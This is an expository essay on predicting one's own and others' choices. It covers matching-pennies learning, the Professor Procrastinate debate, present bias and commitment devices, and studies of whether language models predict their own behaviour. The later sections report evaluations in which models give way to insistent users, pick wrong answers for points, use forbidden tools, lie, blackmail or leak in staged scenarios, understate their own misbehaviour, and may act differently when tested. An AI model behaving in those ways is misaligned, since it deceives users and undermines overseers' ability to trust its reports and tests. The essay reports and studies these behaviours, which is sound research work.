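In competitive games, ordinary self-interested players have a reason to behave like Bob. In matching pennies, Ana and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. Ana wins a dollar from Ben if the pennies match and loses a dollar to him if they don't. If they care only about money and know this about each other, each should play heads half the time. Each then knows the probabilities but not which side the other will choose, and no one could make a better prediction.

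In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) replace the dollars with snacks and drinks. Each player now knows how much they value each prize, but not how much the other player does. They play every day and try to learn from each other's moves.

Suppose at first that they care only about today's round. If Ana expects Ben to play tails, she plays tails to match him. If Ben predicts this, he plays heads, and her prediction is wrong. Whenever each has a definite plan and correctly predicts the other's, one of them wants to switch. So they can both predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

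But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same. Suppose winning with heads is worth 1.03 to Ben, winning with tails is worth 1, and losing is worth -1. He is then indifferent only if he thinks Ana will play heads with probability 203/403, or about 0.504. His prediction depends on the moves he has seen and the beliefs he started with. It doesn't depend on his own tastes, because Ana doesn't know them and they aren't evidence about hers. He could have seen only finitely many sequences of moves, so he could be making only finitely many predictions. If his tastes could have fallen anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that one of these predictions makes him indifferent is zero. The same is true of Ana, so at least one of them predicts badly in every round.

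James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for short-sighted players. Foster and Young extend it to players who also care about future rounds, which is harder because such players can use more complicated strategies. They assume that:

- two players have opposed interests, in a game whose only equilibria require them to randomise among all their moves;
- before play begins, small random changes are made to the payoffs, and each player knows only their own;
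- both players always choose what is best given their predictions, however small the advantage;
- they learn about each other only from the moves they observe.

If the random changes are small enough, it is practically certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, and that their strategies don't approach an equilibrium. This is true regardless of the players' initial beliefs, learning methods or patience. "Never learns" means that the average squared error of the player's predictions doesn't shrink to zero. As Foster and Young put it in their published abstract, the predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", so a player may still predict well in many rounds.

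Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more optimistic conclusion in 1993, showing that rational players do learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose Ana and Ben each assume that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each responds by choosing heads with certainty on some days and tails with certainty on others. Neither is playing with a fixed probability, so neither has given any probability to the other's actual strategy.

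An onlooker may predict better than the players do. Suppose that in a game like matching pennies, each player assumes the other will keep choosing heads as often as in the past, and plays the best response. Over time, the proportion of rounds in which each player chooses heads approaches the equilibrium proportion. The onlooker could then correctly forecast how often Ana will play heads over a year, even though Ben keeps misjudging what she will do tomorrow.

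Foster and Young also extend their result to every game with finitely many players and moves, if the random changes to the payoffs are normally distributed. But this shows only that there is *some* chance that a player never learns. A normal distribution allows very large changes, so any game has some chance of turning into one like matching pennies, though for many games that chance may be tiny.

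Their main result also depends on perfect rationality. If players tossed a coin whenever two options seemed almost equally good, they wouldn't need an exact tie to randomise, and the proof would no longer work. The result also doesn't apply to players who can learn about each other's tastes by talking or who can read each other's strategies, or to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is easy to predict that a player who cares only about her own payoff will defect. Most importantly for trust, the players in matching pennies lose by being predictable, while Ben gets his loan only if Ana can foresee that he will repay it.

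## Planning around your own expected lapses

Ben may need to foresee his choice on Friday as much as Ana does. If he expects to spend the cash, perhaps he shouldn't ask for the loan on Monday, even though nothing will stop him from repaying it. Philosophers usually discuss this problem through Professor Procrastinate, a character in a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version of the case to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978.

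Baker's *Knowing Yourself—And Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process* retells the story of a professor whom a journal invites to review a friend's book. The friend thinks clearly but writes unclearly, so the professor's review would bring out ideas that other reviewers would miss. The worst outcome is no review, which will happen if he accepts and then keeps putting the work off. He is free to write the review, but he knows himself well enough to doubt that he will.

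Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Accept and write the review | 10 |
| Decline | 4 |
| Accept and never write it | −10 |

If *p* is the chance that he writes the review once he has accepted, accepting is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. This exceeds 4 only if *p* is above 0.7. If he has finished three in ten of the reviews he agreed to write, and this one is no different, accepting is worth −4 and he should decline.

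The thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction doesn't rule out his forecast, because the forecast concerns his later choices, not his answer to the journal (White, *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*).

### Actualism and possibilism

Moral philosophers disagree about whether such a forecast should affect what the professor ought to do. They usually simplify the case by assuming that he definitely wouldn't write the review if he accepted. Actualists hold that what he ought to do now depends on what he would actually do afterwards. Declining would have a value of 4 and accepting a value of −10, so they conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists hold that he ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to him over time. The best course is to accept and write the review, so they conclude that he ought to accept.

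Actualists and possibilists can agree about what the professor is able to do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about which of those actions count as options when we judge his choice.

Critics say that possibilism invites disaster. It tells the professor to accept even if accepting and not writing has a value of −1,000 instead of −10. A friend who knew him would surely advise him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replies that advisers should also do the best they can, which sometimes means giving false advice. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

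Other possibilists say that the professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write it. This concedes most of the practical dispute, because the professor has to answer the journal and already knows that he won't write the review.

Possibilism is also hard to believe when nobody else is affected. Christopher Woodard imagines a nervous flyer who would benefit from a trip but wouldn't board the plane if she bought a ticket. She would only waste her money, so it seems obvious that she shouldn't buy one. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that she should buy the ticket, because boarding the plane is under her control.

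One objection to actualism is that it excuses vice. Baker gives an example adapted from the philosopher Jennie Louise. Sarah can prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it. She could keep holding it, but if she tried, she would eventually choose to let go and run, and everyone would die. If she instead sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half the people will survive. Baker thinks she can't justify letting half her colleagues die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could kill nobody.

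Possibilism can be too lenient as well. The Encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could give his spare money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading about why he should give, but who will give only if he reads. Because he could play games tonight and still give tomorrow, possibilism permits him to play, while actualism requires him to read.

Jackson and Pargetter defended a form of actualism on which "ought" depends on the options we are comparing. The professor ought to decline if we compare accepting with declining, but he ought to accept and write the review if we compare whole courses of action. He can't do both, but he can avoid breaking either obligation. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation that he ought to decline because he wouldn't write the review after accepting, so if he accepted and wrote it, that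 reason would no longer hold.

Their solution requires them to say that he ought to accept and write, but deny that he ought to accept. It also leaves him with two instructions when he can send only one reply.

On a different approach, what the professor ought to do depends on what he can ensure now. If he would write the review if he resolved to today, then accepting and writing is an option for him today, and he ought to take it. If he would put off the work whatever he resolved today, it isn't yet an option. This seems the most useful test for someone making a plan, because to apply it he has to find out how much a resolution will achieve. But it doesn't fully answer the charge of excusing vice, since people whose resolutions never last would have fewer obligations.

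Baker thinks neither side can win, because ordinary morality contains conflicting principles. His example is Bob, a tennis player so angry at losing that he will hit his opponent if he goes to the net to shake hands. We think Bob's temper gives him a decisive reason to stay away from the net, and that someone who acts on a decisive moral reason is justified. But we also think Bob's rudeness in walking off can't be justified by the fact that he would otherwise have freely chosen to do something worse.

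Perhaps Bob made the best choice he could trust himself to carry out and still owes his opponent an apology. Accepting this means giving up the principle that acting on a decisive moral reason always justifies the act. Baker allows exceptions for people who can't meet all their obligations, such as someone who has made two incompatible promises, but he points out that Bob could have shaken hands peacefully. Even so, what Bob should do given his temper and what his opponent may hold against him seem to be separate questions, and only the first depends on predicting how Bob will behave.

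The debate usually assumes that there is a fact about what the professor would do if he accepted. *Probabilism* proposes a third position for people who think the future is open. The calculation with *p* doesn't require such a fact either, but it has other problems.

### When a forecast becomes an excuse

In *I won't do it! Self-prediction, moral obligation and moral deliberation*, Louise (2009) argues that predictions of one's own wrongdoing can affect one's obligations, and that one may use them in deliberating under certain conditions. White tries to say where the limits are.

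He gives the example of a man whose phone calls with his mother usually go badly. The best thing the man could do on Mother's Day is call her and be kind. But he expects that he would say something cruel on the phone, so he emails her instead. This seems a responsible way to deal with a bad temper.

Berislav Marušić would object that the caller is trying to predict something he should decide. White answers that the caller doesn't deny that he would be responsible for what he said. He only recognises that he can't settle now what he will say, because he may abandon today's resolution once the conversation starts. That is a fault in him as an agent, but he has to deal with it, and pretending he doesn't have it would be worse for his mother.

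White describes Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he reasons that he may as well tell it now, when it will impress some popular people. Similarly, a man on a strict diet predicts that he will soon give up, so he sees no point in refusing a pizza today.

Calculating expected value can't distinguish these cases. If Pierre is going to betray his friend anyway, betraying him for some benefit is better than for nothing. Pierre's selfishness isn't the problem either. White thinks it would be just as wrong for him to tell the secret to cheer somebody up, and the dieter affects only himself.

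White's solution is to limit which reasons can support the second-best option, by asking whether each reason also counts against the best option. The caller sends an email to avoid hurting his mother, which is also a reason to call her and be kind. Pierre wants to impress people, which is a reason against keeping the secret, and loyalty to his friend already outweighs it. White argues that Pierre's expected disloyalty can't make that reason count again. Otherwise he would benefit from a flaw in his own character, gaining something a more loyal friend would have had to give up. White calls this limit an anti-opportunism constraint.

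The constraint can change what Professor Procrastinate should do. Suppose that 3 of the 4 points for declining come from a holiday he could take only if he declined. The holiday is also a reason against accepting and writing the review, but the value of the review outweighs it. On White's account, he therefore has to leave the holiday out, which reduces the value of declining to 1. Accepting is then better if his chance of writing the review is above 0.55, instead of 0.7. If the chance is 0.6, he should take the holiday according to an expected-value calculation, but accept the review and try to write it according to White's rule.

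At a chance of 0.6, following the rule means the professor gives up an option worth 4 for one worth 2. If his forecast is right, this makes things worse on average, so White has to hold that how we treat our own flaws matters apart from the results. The dieter's case may not need such a strong claim, because his forecast depends partly on what he does today. As Nozick argued about broken rules, one lapse can make the next more likely.

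White allows Pierre to reveal the secret now if he would otherwise blurt it out later, when that would harm his friend much more. Protecting his friend's reputation is also a reason to keep the secret, so this reason passes the test.

Patty's case is harder to classify. She is trying to give up smoking but expects to fail, so she keeps an almost full packet of cigarettes to save $10 when she starts again. Thrift isn't a reason against quitting, so the anti-opportunism constraint doesn't rule this out. Keeping the packet seems wrong because having cigarettes in the house makes her more likely to fail, whereas keeping an expensive ashtray for the same reason would be harmless. White considers whether people should ignore or discount the costs of failure when an act would help them succeed, but he is unsure. He notes that an ordinary calculation might give the right answer. For example, if quitting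 is worth $20,000 to Patty, she should throw the packet away when doing so raises her chance of success by more than 0.05 percentage points.

Predicting your own choices can also give you a reason to attempt something good. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) describes people who become whistleblowers or adopt a child partly because they are confident that their resolve will hold. Nobody accuses them of treating themselves as objects. So, Hieronymi argues, using evidence about your later decisions can't be the problem when you expect to be weak. The problem is that you expect to decide differently from how you now want to decide, so you have to plan around your later self almost as you would around another person.

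Hieronymi thinks it is usually best to find a way to do what you have most reason to do. A parent who knows that she can't bear to let her child cry can leave the house and let her partner handle the evening. A professor who expects to neglect a review can bet on finishing it. If no such method is available, the professor should decline the review, because relying on a firmer resolution would put other people at risk. Hieronymi doesn't regard declining as bad faith. On her reading of Jean-Paul Sartre, bad faith would be pretending that the prediction settles the matter without a further decision, or that today's decision is enough to ensure the action.

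### Present bias

Economists have a simple model of why people know what is best for them but then do something else. Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort on the day you do it and brings 10 units of benefit some time later. Suppose also that you have present bias, meaning you give extra weight to whatever is immediate, and that you count any delayed effort or benefit at half its value.

| | Cost | Benefit | Net value |
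|---|---|---|---|
| A week before | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| On the day | 6 | 5 | −1 |

A week before a task, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so you halve both and the task looks worth doing. On the day, the effort is immediate and counts in full, but the benefit is still halved. You now prefer not to do the task, although you have learned nothing new about it.

A *naive* person doesn't expect this change, so he predicts that he will do the task. A *sophisticated* person has the same present bias but knows it, so she predicts that she won't. Naivety differs from possibilism because it is a mistake about oneself. A possibilist may be certain that he won't write a review and still think he ought to agree to write it.

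A week before, the naive person would pay up to 2 for the opportunity to do the task, and then not use it. The sophisticated person would pay nothing for the opportunity alone, but she would pay up to 2 for a commitment device, which is an arrangement that makes her later lapse impossible or more expensive. Ulysses used one when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. A penalty would also work. If she has to pay slightly more than 1 on the spot for skipping the task, she will do the task and never pay.

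People can also know about their present bias but underestimate it. Suppose you halve delayed payoffs but expect to count them at 55 per cent of their value. You then predict that on the day the task will look worth 5.5 − 6, or −0.5, so you conclude that a penalty of 0.75 is enough. When the day comes, the task is worth −1 to you, so you skip it and pay the penalty. You would have been better off with no device. If you expected to count delayed payoffs at more than 60 per cent, you wouldn't see any need for one.

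### How well people predict themselves

Economists can use gyms to compare what people expect of themselves with what they do. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a contract with a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit. They could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. On average, they lost about $600 over their membership by not doing so.

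A sophisticated person might choose such a contract because each visit is free once she has paid the monthly fee. But other evidence in the study points to naivety. In a small survey, gym members expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice the average attendance in the data. And members who stopped going took more than two months to cancel, paying an average of $187 in fees during that time. They presumably kept expecting to go back or to cancel soon. These figures may exaggerate how optimistic people are in general, because people who know they won't exercise don't join gyms.

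Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2019) measured present bias and self-prediction more directly, in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. Over seven sessions, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various rates of pay, immediately or on a later date. They also predicted how many they would choose when the later date arrived. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they had to start at once, as if they counted delayed payoffs at about 83 per cent of their value. When predicting their choices, they anticipated little of this drop.

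This bias is much milder than the one in the example above. At 83 per cent, a task that takes 6 units of effort and later brings 10 units of benefit still has a net value of 2.3 on the day, so even someone with present bias would do it if he had only one chance. But if he can put it off without penalty and believes that he will do it tomorrow, waiting is worth 83 per cent of 4, or about 3.3, so he waits, and tomorrow he reasons in the same way. Ted O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in 1999 that a naive person can keep postponing a task that he would do today if he realised that the alternative was never doing it. This fits Professor Procrastinate better than a single moment of weakness does, because he doesn't have to dislike reviewing very much as long as he always believes that he will start tomorrow.

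People can be better at predicting others than at predicting themselves. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students how they and their peers would behave in situations that called for generosity.

| | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
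| Amount given to charity out of $5 | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

In all three cases, the students overestimated their own generosity by much more than other people's. On average, they predicted their peers' cooperation almost exactly. Epley and Dunning's later studies suggested that this happens because people consider how most others behave when they predict someone else's choices, but set this information aside when they predict their own.

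These group averages don't show that a stranger can predict your choice better than you can. Epley and Dunning reported in *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006) that people's predictions about themselves were more biased than predictions by others, but better at distinguishing those who would act from those who wouldn't. A forecaster can rank people well and still give everybody too high a probability, like the lender whose credences were 0.99 and 0.98. So a prediction based on real self-knowledge may still need to be lowered. If Professor Procrastinate feels 80 per cent sure that he will write the review, but people who feel as he does write only 40 per cent of the time, accepting is worth −2 rather than 6.

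Experience may reduce the bias. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked customers of an American payday lender how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks. Their average estimate was 70 per cent, and 74 per cent borrowed again. Payday borrowers face the same decision every few weeks and see each time whether they borrowed. Most people have far fewer chances to learn whether they will keep up a diet or finish a book review, and they can dismiss a past failure as an exception.

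### Paying for commitment

Professor Procrastinate could accept the invitation and give a colleague a large cheque to cash if he misses the deadline. If this raised his chance of writing the review from 0.3 to 0.8, the value of accepting would rise from −4 to 6, which is 2 more than the value of declining. He should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 on average for the arrangement, including any penalties.

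Some people accept limits on their own future choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings away until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, so its only advantage was that they couldn't take the money out. Twenty-eight per cent of them opened one. After a year, the savings of those offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group. In another Philippine experiment, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) invited smokers to deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent signed up, but smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who hadn't. A surprise test at twelve months gave a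 similar result.

A person may refuse a commitment device because she wants to be able to change her mind for good reasons, so she isn't necessarily naive. Suppose she can bind herself completely to the task that costs 6 and brings 10, but there is a chance *q* that she will be ill on the day, which would raise the cost to 20. A week before, binding herself is worth 2 − 7*q*, so she should refuse if she thinks *q* is above about 29 per cent.

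Accepting a commitment device doesn't show that someone understands herself, either. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised going too rarely and others that penalised going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Few people can have needed both, so many of these choices probably reflected confusion or a wish to please the researchers. People who accepted contracts were hardly more present-biased, or more aware of present bias, than people who refused. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their bias, demand for the contracts fell, although under the simple model it should have risen.

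The contracts made members exercise more, but Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering them left people worse off overall. Anett John (2020) found a similar danger among bank customers in the Philippines who could choose their own penalty for missing savings deposits. More than half of those who signed up broke their plan and paid the penalty. She suggests that many chose a penalty too small to change their behaviour, as people who underestimate their present bias would.

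Commitment can also work without a fine. Laura Derksen and colleagues offered men in Malawi who were at high risk of HIV either an appointment for a test or a financial contract under which they would lose money if they didn't get tested. Appointments more than doubled the rate of testing, while most of the men who took the financial contract lost their money. An appointment reminds people of what they planned and gives them a definite time to do it, and they lose nothing if they miss it.

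## Whether language models can predict their own behaviour

Professor Procrastinate can count the reviews he has finished before he predicts whether he will write the next one. A language model usually has no record of its earlier conversations, but it readily answers when asked what it would do. Suppose a company wants to use a model as a tutor and asks it how often it would give up a correct answer because a pupil insisted on a wrong one. The model answers 20 per cent of the time. The company then runs a thousand conversations with simulated pupils, and the model gives way in 200 of them.

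The forecast was right, but the model may have made it without privileged self-knowledge, meaning knowledge of oneself that an outsider with the same evidence would lack. AI assistants often give way when users push back, and people have written a lot about this, so the model could have learned a realistic figure from its training text. Another model could then have made the same forecast. To test for privileged self-knowledge, researchers have to compare the model's forecast with an outsider's.

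Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that an AI system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the model can run it, as some of the programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma ran each other. The paper gives the example of a man whose temperature is taken while he sleeps. When he wakes and is shown the thermometer, he can say correctly whether he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it.

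### Training a model to predict its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known evidence that language models can predict their own behaviour. The researchers asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might see the start of a sentence and have to name the second character of the text it would add. Other questions asked whether it would continue a series with an even number, or whether it would recommend the more profitable of two options. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step. The researchers then gave each model the prompt itself in a separate conversation and compared its response with its prediction.

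At first the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first's, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. They suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report a property of it.

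A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers changed how a trained model behaved by training it on another model's responses, without telling it about the change. Its forecasts followed its new behaviour, so the model wasn't just repeating facts about its old behaviour. But the method failed when a model had to predict something about a long output, such as a story. Training also didn't make models better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

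### Whether similarity explains the advantage

David Lewis thought a replica was the best basis for a prediction, and every model is a perfect replica of itself. Llama may therefore have predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did just because GPT-4o was a poor replica of Llama. If so, a close relative of Llama might have predicted that behaviour as well as Llama did.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this idea with 21 openly available models. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can see directly that it assigns a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here". They can also ask it which sentence is better English. Song and colleagues compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models differed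 from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. But a model's answers didn't match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched those of closely related models. The match was also weak overall, even though both the answers and the probabilities usually identified the grammatical sentence. The models seem to have used somewhat different knowledge to answer questions about sentences than to produce them.

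This doesn't refute *Looking Inward*, because the models in the grammar study weren't trained to predict themselves. The questions were also about English, so a model could answer them from what it had learned about grammar, without using its own probabilities. But the study does show that a comparison was missing, since nobody had trained a near-twin of Llama to predict Llama.

If a nearly identical model predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, it would be debatable whether Llama's success counted as self-knowledge. If Ben predicts his answer to a sum by doing the sum, he will be right, and so will anyone who calculates as he does, but he hasn't needed any belief about himself. Such a prediction can still be useful to someone without access to a nearly identical model.

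A model's report can also depend on its internal state without giving the model any advantage over outsiders. In their paper on privileged access, Song and colleagues asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after being told to write a "crazy" sentence and "low" after being told to write a factual one, whatever the setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that read the same sentences.

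### Noticing a thought that someone else put there

A model can describe itself correctly in two quite different ways. It can have a theory of what it is like, as Ben might think of himself as careless with money because his friends say so. Or it can detect something that is happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for the second:

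- the description is accurate;
- it would have been different if the internal state had been different;
- the model didn't work it out by reading its own earlier output;
- the model registered that it was in the state before describing it, and wasn't just blurting out a word the state made likely.

A model that calls itself a "transformer" because its training text did so meets the first condition but not the second. Lindsey tested the second directly by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Lindsey recorded the activations that text in capital letters produced, subtracted the activations that a neutral text produced, and added the difference to the model's activations while it was answering whether it noticed an injected thought.

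When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. Anthropic's Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named injected concepts about 20 per cent of the time when the injection had the right strength and location.

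In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and then asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore seems to have depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text.

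These experiments are better evidence of inner observation than a correct forecast would be, because the researcher controls the state that the model reports. But Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, that nobody injects concepts in ordinary use, and that models may invent the rest of what they say about the experience. The fourth condition has only indirect support. A model could also detect its present state without foreseeing its choice, just as Bob the tennis player could notice that he was angry and still be wrong about whether he would hit his opponent.

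### Comparing self-reports with an outside view

The largest study of whether models know their own tendencies is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. It covers twelve entries: six small or medium-sized models, and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers measured behaviour with nine evaluations:

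- accuracy on exam questions;
- giving up correct answers when a user disagrees;
- choosing wrong answers that earn more points;
- treating applicants differently by age, race or sex;
- using forbidden tools under pressure;
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer;
- handing that customer over to a human;
- lying under pressure;
- blackmail, leaking and letting someone die in staged scenarios.

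Each evaluation measures how often the model shows a behaviour in several situations. In the test of giving up correct answers, each exam subject is a situation, and the model gives up correct answers more often in some subjects than in others. A prediction method has to forecast the rate in each situation. Its score is the correlation between its forecasts and the measured rates, or 0 if it makes the same forecast for every situation.

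The researchers tried fifteen methods. This table shows the average correlations for the most important ones.

| What the forecast is based on | Model asked about itself | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 (another model reading the same record) |
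| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.35 (average of other models' forecasts about themselves) |
| Other models' measured behaviour | – | 0.53 |

Without extra information, a model's account of what it would do was almost useless for predicting its behaviour. More information improved its predictions, but it improved outsiders' predictions at least as much. When a model saw the exact items, it predicted its own behaviour no better by thinking about itself than by thinking about "capable AI agents in general". Its answers also correlated nearly as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

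Models gained nothing from knowing whose record they were reading. Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read the records of all six, and the average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

The figure of 0.53 comes from averaging how the other models behaved in the same situations, information the models didn't have when they answered questions about themselves. It shows how alike models are, and Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as a score that self-prediction has to beat. The fairest tests of self-knowledge give both sides the same information, as in the comparison of 0.24 with 0.28.

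### How much there was to know

Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain sampling error. Suppose a model gives way on 30 per cent of history questions in the long run, but the researchers test it on only 20 questions. It will typically give way on four to eight of them, so the measured rate could easily be 20 or 40 per cent. The noise ceiling is the correlation a perfect forecaster would be expected to reach despite this error. If two separate sets of measurements would correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is the square root of 0.64, or 0.8, and a forecast that correlates at 0.4 reaches half the ceiling.

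Blandfort and Pawar left out cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the model's behaviour never varied. In the remaining cases, models that saw the exact items typically reached 27 per cent of the ceiling, so noisy measurement doesn't explain their poor scores.

The models might also have behaved so alike that a general theory of AI assistants would predict each one as well as self-knowledge could. The researchers estimated the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation with other models' average behaviour and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, for example, the share is 56 per cent. The researchers found a share of only about 4 per cent for exam accuracy, because models mostly do worse on the same subjects, but about 97 per cent for breaking the airline's rules.

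Self-knowledge should therefore be most useful in the two airline evaluations. With the exact items, models scored better there when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general (0.11 against −0.09 for breaking rules, and 0.22 against 0.02 for handing over the customer). But other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21). Each score also depended on just seven situations, and the models saw only the start of what could become a long exchange. This seems too little to count as evidence of self-knowledge, though a larger study might look for some in these evaluations.

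### Flattering answers

A model's forecasts can correlate strongly with its behaviour and still all be far too low. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of their own behaviour rates were too low by 19 percentage points on average. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave estimates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they gave higher estimates for themselves than for other agents.

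The wording of the question may explain part of this. When the researchers asked "would you", models often stated a policy, such as "I would not", but when asked about a typical assistant, they estimated a frequency. In one comparison, 72 per cent of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of those about AI agents in general. The guest at the bed and breakfast also answered a question about his breakfast by deciding what to have. His decision normally leads him to order it, but a model's stated policy does not affect the separate conversations in which researchers measure its behaviour.

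The bias grew when a question made the behaviour sound worse. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose high-scoring answers 75 per cent of the time. When it was told that this meant picking wrong answers for points, its prediction fell to zero.

Asking about AI agents in general removes most of the average bias but doesn't make individual forecasts more accurate. The typical error was 27 points for general questions based on a description and 25 points for questions about the model itself. When models predicted the choice of wrong answers that score higher, their forecasts were 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for others, so a flattering answer isn't always less accurate. The researchers added the comparison of levels after seeing the test results and treat it as descriptive.

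A model might know what it would do and hide it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which people say only how many behaviours on a list apply to them. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of how common it is, without anyone having to admit to it. The technique revealed no hidden self-knowledge in the six smaller models, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

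### Larger models and other limits

The leading models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their advantage in correlation was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.17. This interval is too wide to rule out a useful gain, and wider than Blandfort and Pawar had hoped. Where the leading models did improve, they became better at predicting AI assistants in general, including smaller models. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to describe themselves somewhat better (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few models this could easily be chance.

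The researchers wrote down thirteen expected results before scoring the final test. Nine held, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures concerned models' apparent self-knowledge about exam accuracy and forbidden tools, which was present in the earlier data but not in the final test.

They also admit that all nine evaluations are public and that the reasoning models were run only at low reasoning effort. Several leading models never misbehaved in some of the staged scenarios, so there was no variation to predict. The controls can't show whether these models would always behave this well or had recognised that they were being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, its forecast could be right about ordinary use even if it is wrong about the test.

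### Training on one's own record

A model that can't predict its own tendencies might still be trained to do so. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on measurements of the tendency to agree, which is how much more often a model endorses something when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". The table gives the correlation between each model's forecasts and its behaviour on topics left out of the training.

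| | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

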